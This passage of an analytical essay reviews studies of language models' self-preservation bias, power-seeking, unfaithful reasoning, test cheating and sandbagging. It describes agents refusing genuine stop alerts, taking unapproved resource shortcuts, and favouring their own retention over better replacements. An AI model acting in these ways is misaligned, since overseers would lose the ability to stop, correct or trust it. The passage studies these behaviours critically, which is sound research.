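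To detect this, the researchers trained *probes*, small programs that read a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it works. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether the hint would change its answer about as well as a separate language model that read the complete reasoning afterwards. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than that language model. The model's leaning towards the hint was therefore partly detectable before it wrote the argument meant to justify its answer.

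This resembles human rationalisation, but it lacks the motive to believe a conclusion that defines self-deception. The caffeine drinkers had a reason to want the article to be false, whereas the models had no stake in whether the answer was A or B. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so someone who changes an answer because of it may be reasoning well. The models' fault was that they gave a misleading account of why they chose their answers, which can deceive a reader even if the model has no false belief about the question.

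*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models whether a better-performing candidate should replace the system in use. Each model is assigned sometimes one role and sometimes the other, which gives it something closer to a stake in the answer. When the candidate was only slightly better, models assigned the role of the system in use tended to favour keeping themselves. As candidates, most favoured themselves if they had any advantage. The bias shrank as the performance gap grew. The paper compares these results with a neutral control to separate the bias from ordinary caution about replacing something that works.

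Self-deception would produce a bias that is strongest when the evidence is close, because a small difference is easier to explain away than a large one. But an agent with accurate beliefs would show the same bias if it slightly preferred to stay in use. It would know that the candidate was better and recommend itself anyway, until the difference outweighed its preference. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find out what the model believed about the candidate, separately from what it recommended.

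Models' accounts of their own misconduct are also hard to interpret. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed. A model might say this because it is lying, has deceived itself, or has misread the rules. AISI accepts that some of the answers may come from misunderstanding.

Research on honesty towards others is more encouraging. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models leaned towards honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning first made them more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally increased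 the effect. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

The evidence suggests that the models had not found good arguments for honesty. Yuan and colleagues asked another model to predict recommendations from the reasoning that came before them. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, and about 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, when it was dishonest. Dishonest recommendations also often became honest when the researchers reworded the dilemma, ran the model again or added random noise to its activations, while honest ones seldom changed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honesty is the more stable state of these networks, so almost any extended activity, including reasoning, tends to move them towards it.

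This result gives the no-delusion thesis little support. The models were advising on whether to deceive *somebody else*, and they could have advised honestly or dishonestly while holding the same accurate beliefs. If their reasoning did not work by supplying arguments, the result also doesn't show an agent recognizing that dishonesty is irrational.

### How often models seek power

The power theorems don't predict how often a trained model will seek power. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues created *InstrumentalEval*, a set of 76 written tasks, to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue convergent instrumental goals. Each task gives a model a role and a problem, and a second model judges whether the response shows signs of behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people.

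In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used these tasks to follow one model through its training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released copies from many stages. Its responses showed signs of instrumental goals on 25.0% of the tasks after it learned to imitate examples, and on 38.2% after it was trained on people's preferences between answers. The next stage was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in this stage and fell to 11.8% by the end.

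If reinforcement learning steadily strengthened a drive for power, the rate should have kept rising, but it fell. One explanation is that training on mathematics problems doesn't reward gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, so the model focuses on solving the problems. Another is that the model became less likely to *express* such reasoning, while whatever produced it remained. Alparslan and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations from the responses alone.

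The peak is also less certain than the fall, because a second judge agreed with the first on 88% of responses from the final model but on only 55% of those from near the peak. With 76 tasks, one changed verdict moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Some prompts practically invite bad behaviour, such as a request to describe steps that people might not notice. Responses to these prompts may reflect a willingness to play along more than any goal of the model's own.

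Two later benchmarks let agents act instead of describing what they would do. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a computer in a sealed test environment. Each model completed ten runs of ten tasks in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models. An automatic judge flagged 51 of these for power-seeking, defined as taking more access or resources than the task needed, evading oversight or resisting being switched off. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%.

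In two of the conditions, the instructions warned the model that it would face termination if it failed too many tests. The warning alone did not increase power-seeking, which the judge found at an average rate of 1% with the warning and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the warning mostly by repairing its earlier failures, and it openly gave the threshold as its reason. A model that does this is preserving itself without seeking unchecked power, like an employee who works harder to avoid dismissal.

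Task difficulty affected power-seeking more than the threat did. Models sought power in 8.7% of the tasks that took them 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but Azarm and colleagues attribute much of it to confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks, and it began some of them before receiving instructions, guessing what they required.

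Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to establish *why* agents take such steps. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a service running when its budget is too small. It can scale the service down and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without approval. Ten models faced eight versions of every task three times, and they took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The versions differed in one respect at a time:

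| Change | Compared with | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The official procedure cannot succeed | ordinary version | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | ordinary version | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | ordinary version | +4.8 |
| The instructions call success critical | ordinary version | 0.0 |
| The instructions add a threat to survival | "critical" version | −0.5 |
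| The shortcut is useless | "permitted" version | −7.6 |

The bottom row is the best evidence in these studies for means-end reasoning. The rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, but the agents took it almost only when it helped. The top row also fits this explanation. So does the order of events, because in most of the cases confirmed on review, the agent had tried the official procedure first. But by these figures, about 18 of the 86 cases come from versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so 5.1% overstates how often the agents broke a rule.

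The lack of any effect from higher stakes is harder to reconcile with an expected utility maximiser. If an agent has a fixed aversion to breaking rules, a sufficiently valuable task should outweigh it. Either the models did not weigh the rule against the task in this way, or calling a task critical did not make them value it more. The finding also bears on a concern quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) that cheating on small tasks foreshadows trouble where the stakes are higher. The agents took neither more nor fewer shortcuts when the instructions called success critical.

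Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' intentions. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models that had taken the most shortcuts took them again in 13 of 18 runs where the official procedure could not succeed. Either giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck or reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. These changes would have had less effect on an agent determined to gain resources.

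### Orders to stop and attempts to keep a goal

Azarm and colleagues also sent some agents a security alert telling them to abandon their task partway through. The alert included a code from the agents' original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. The researchers recorded this as resistance to having a goal changed and left it out of the power-seeking rates. Including it would have changed those rates substantially.

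The models' stated reasons for ignoring the alerts were doubts about whether they were genuine. Claude suspected that somebody had stolen the code and was impersonating the operator. GPT-5.2 demanded a signed message, although the system had no procedure for signing one. An agent that wants to obey its operator has good reason to ignore an order it believes is probably forged. Similarly, a robot in the off-switch game stops deferring to the human once it trusts its own judgement more than the human's. Such an agent isn't protecting its goal or its survival. But the alerts were genuine, so an operator who needed to stop these agents would have failed for a reason unrelated to a desire for power.

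Other reports describe behaviour closer to the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately performed badly in a test to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. A LessWrong post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, describes evidence that models sometimes take into account how their present behaviour will affect later versions, which they may call future versions of themselves. Whether such behaviour is welcome depends on the goal the model protects.

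### Capability or training

If reason alone restrained agents, more capable models should behave better. Gray Swan's ranking seems to fit this prediction, since the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, including their newest, but AISI's results do not fit it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs per model, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance. AISI saw no clear trend with capability in either direction and concluded that the details of training, including safety training, play a substantial part.

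AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Another AI system simulated everything the model did, and AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity. Two months later, the updated GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating on Gray Swan's tracker. The two tests measure different things, so they don't prove that OpenAI corrected the problem, but they give little reason to think that capability has a steady effect on behaviour.

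Results on model size also don't support the hopeful view. Alparslan and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3, one with more than four times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the other. The larger version gave more responses with signs of instrumental goals, both before reinforcement learning (35.5% against 25.0%) and after it (22.4% against 11.8%). Reinforcement learning lowered the rate in both versions.

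The effect of training is easier to establish than the effect of capability, because researchers can change the training and keep the same starting model. Africa and Ting did this by changing what determined the reward. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Changing capability alone is hard, because developers make models more capable largely by training them, which may also alter their goals.

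Letting the same model think for longer comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, since its training does not change. Longer thinking made models more honest in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas. In *SysAdmin*, agents that spent more steps on a task misbehaved more, but they were also the agents having the most trouble. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* suggests that, after a long struggle with an obstacle, a model may accurately predict what an action would lead to without that prediction having much effect on its actions. More thinking may therefore help in a dilemma without helping an agent that is focused on getting past an obstacle.

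A model can also appear well behaved because it lacks ability. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record in *SysAdmin*, with no confirmed power-seeking in 400 tasks. It usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five steps, completed at most 43% of its work, and never opened the test files that other models had exploited. A more persistent version might have found the same opportunities.

Even a very low rate of misbehaviour in a commercial model is weak evidence for the restraint thesis, which concerns what agents do by default. Companies train these models to follow rules and refuse harmful requests, so their good behaviour may come from that training. Tests of systems before such training are more informative, but the results are mixed. The signs of instrumental goals in OLMo-3 fell below their starting level during reinforcement learning, whereas o3 paid increasing attention to what it believed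 its graders wanted.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their 1,680 transcripts and found 11 in which a model clearly suspected a test, and in ten of those it did not take the shortcut. These cases are too few to explain the low overall rate, but the search could find only suspicions that a model had put into words. AISI's experience suggests that written reasoning leaves a lot out, since the models it tested often cheated without mentioning it there.
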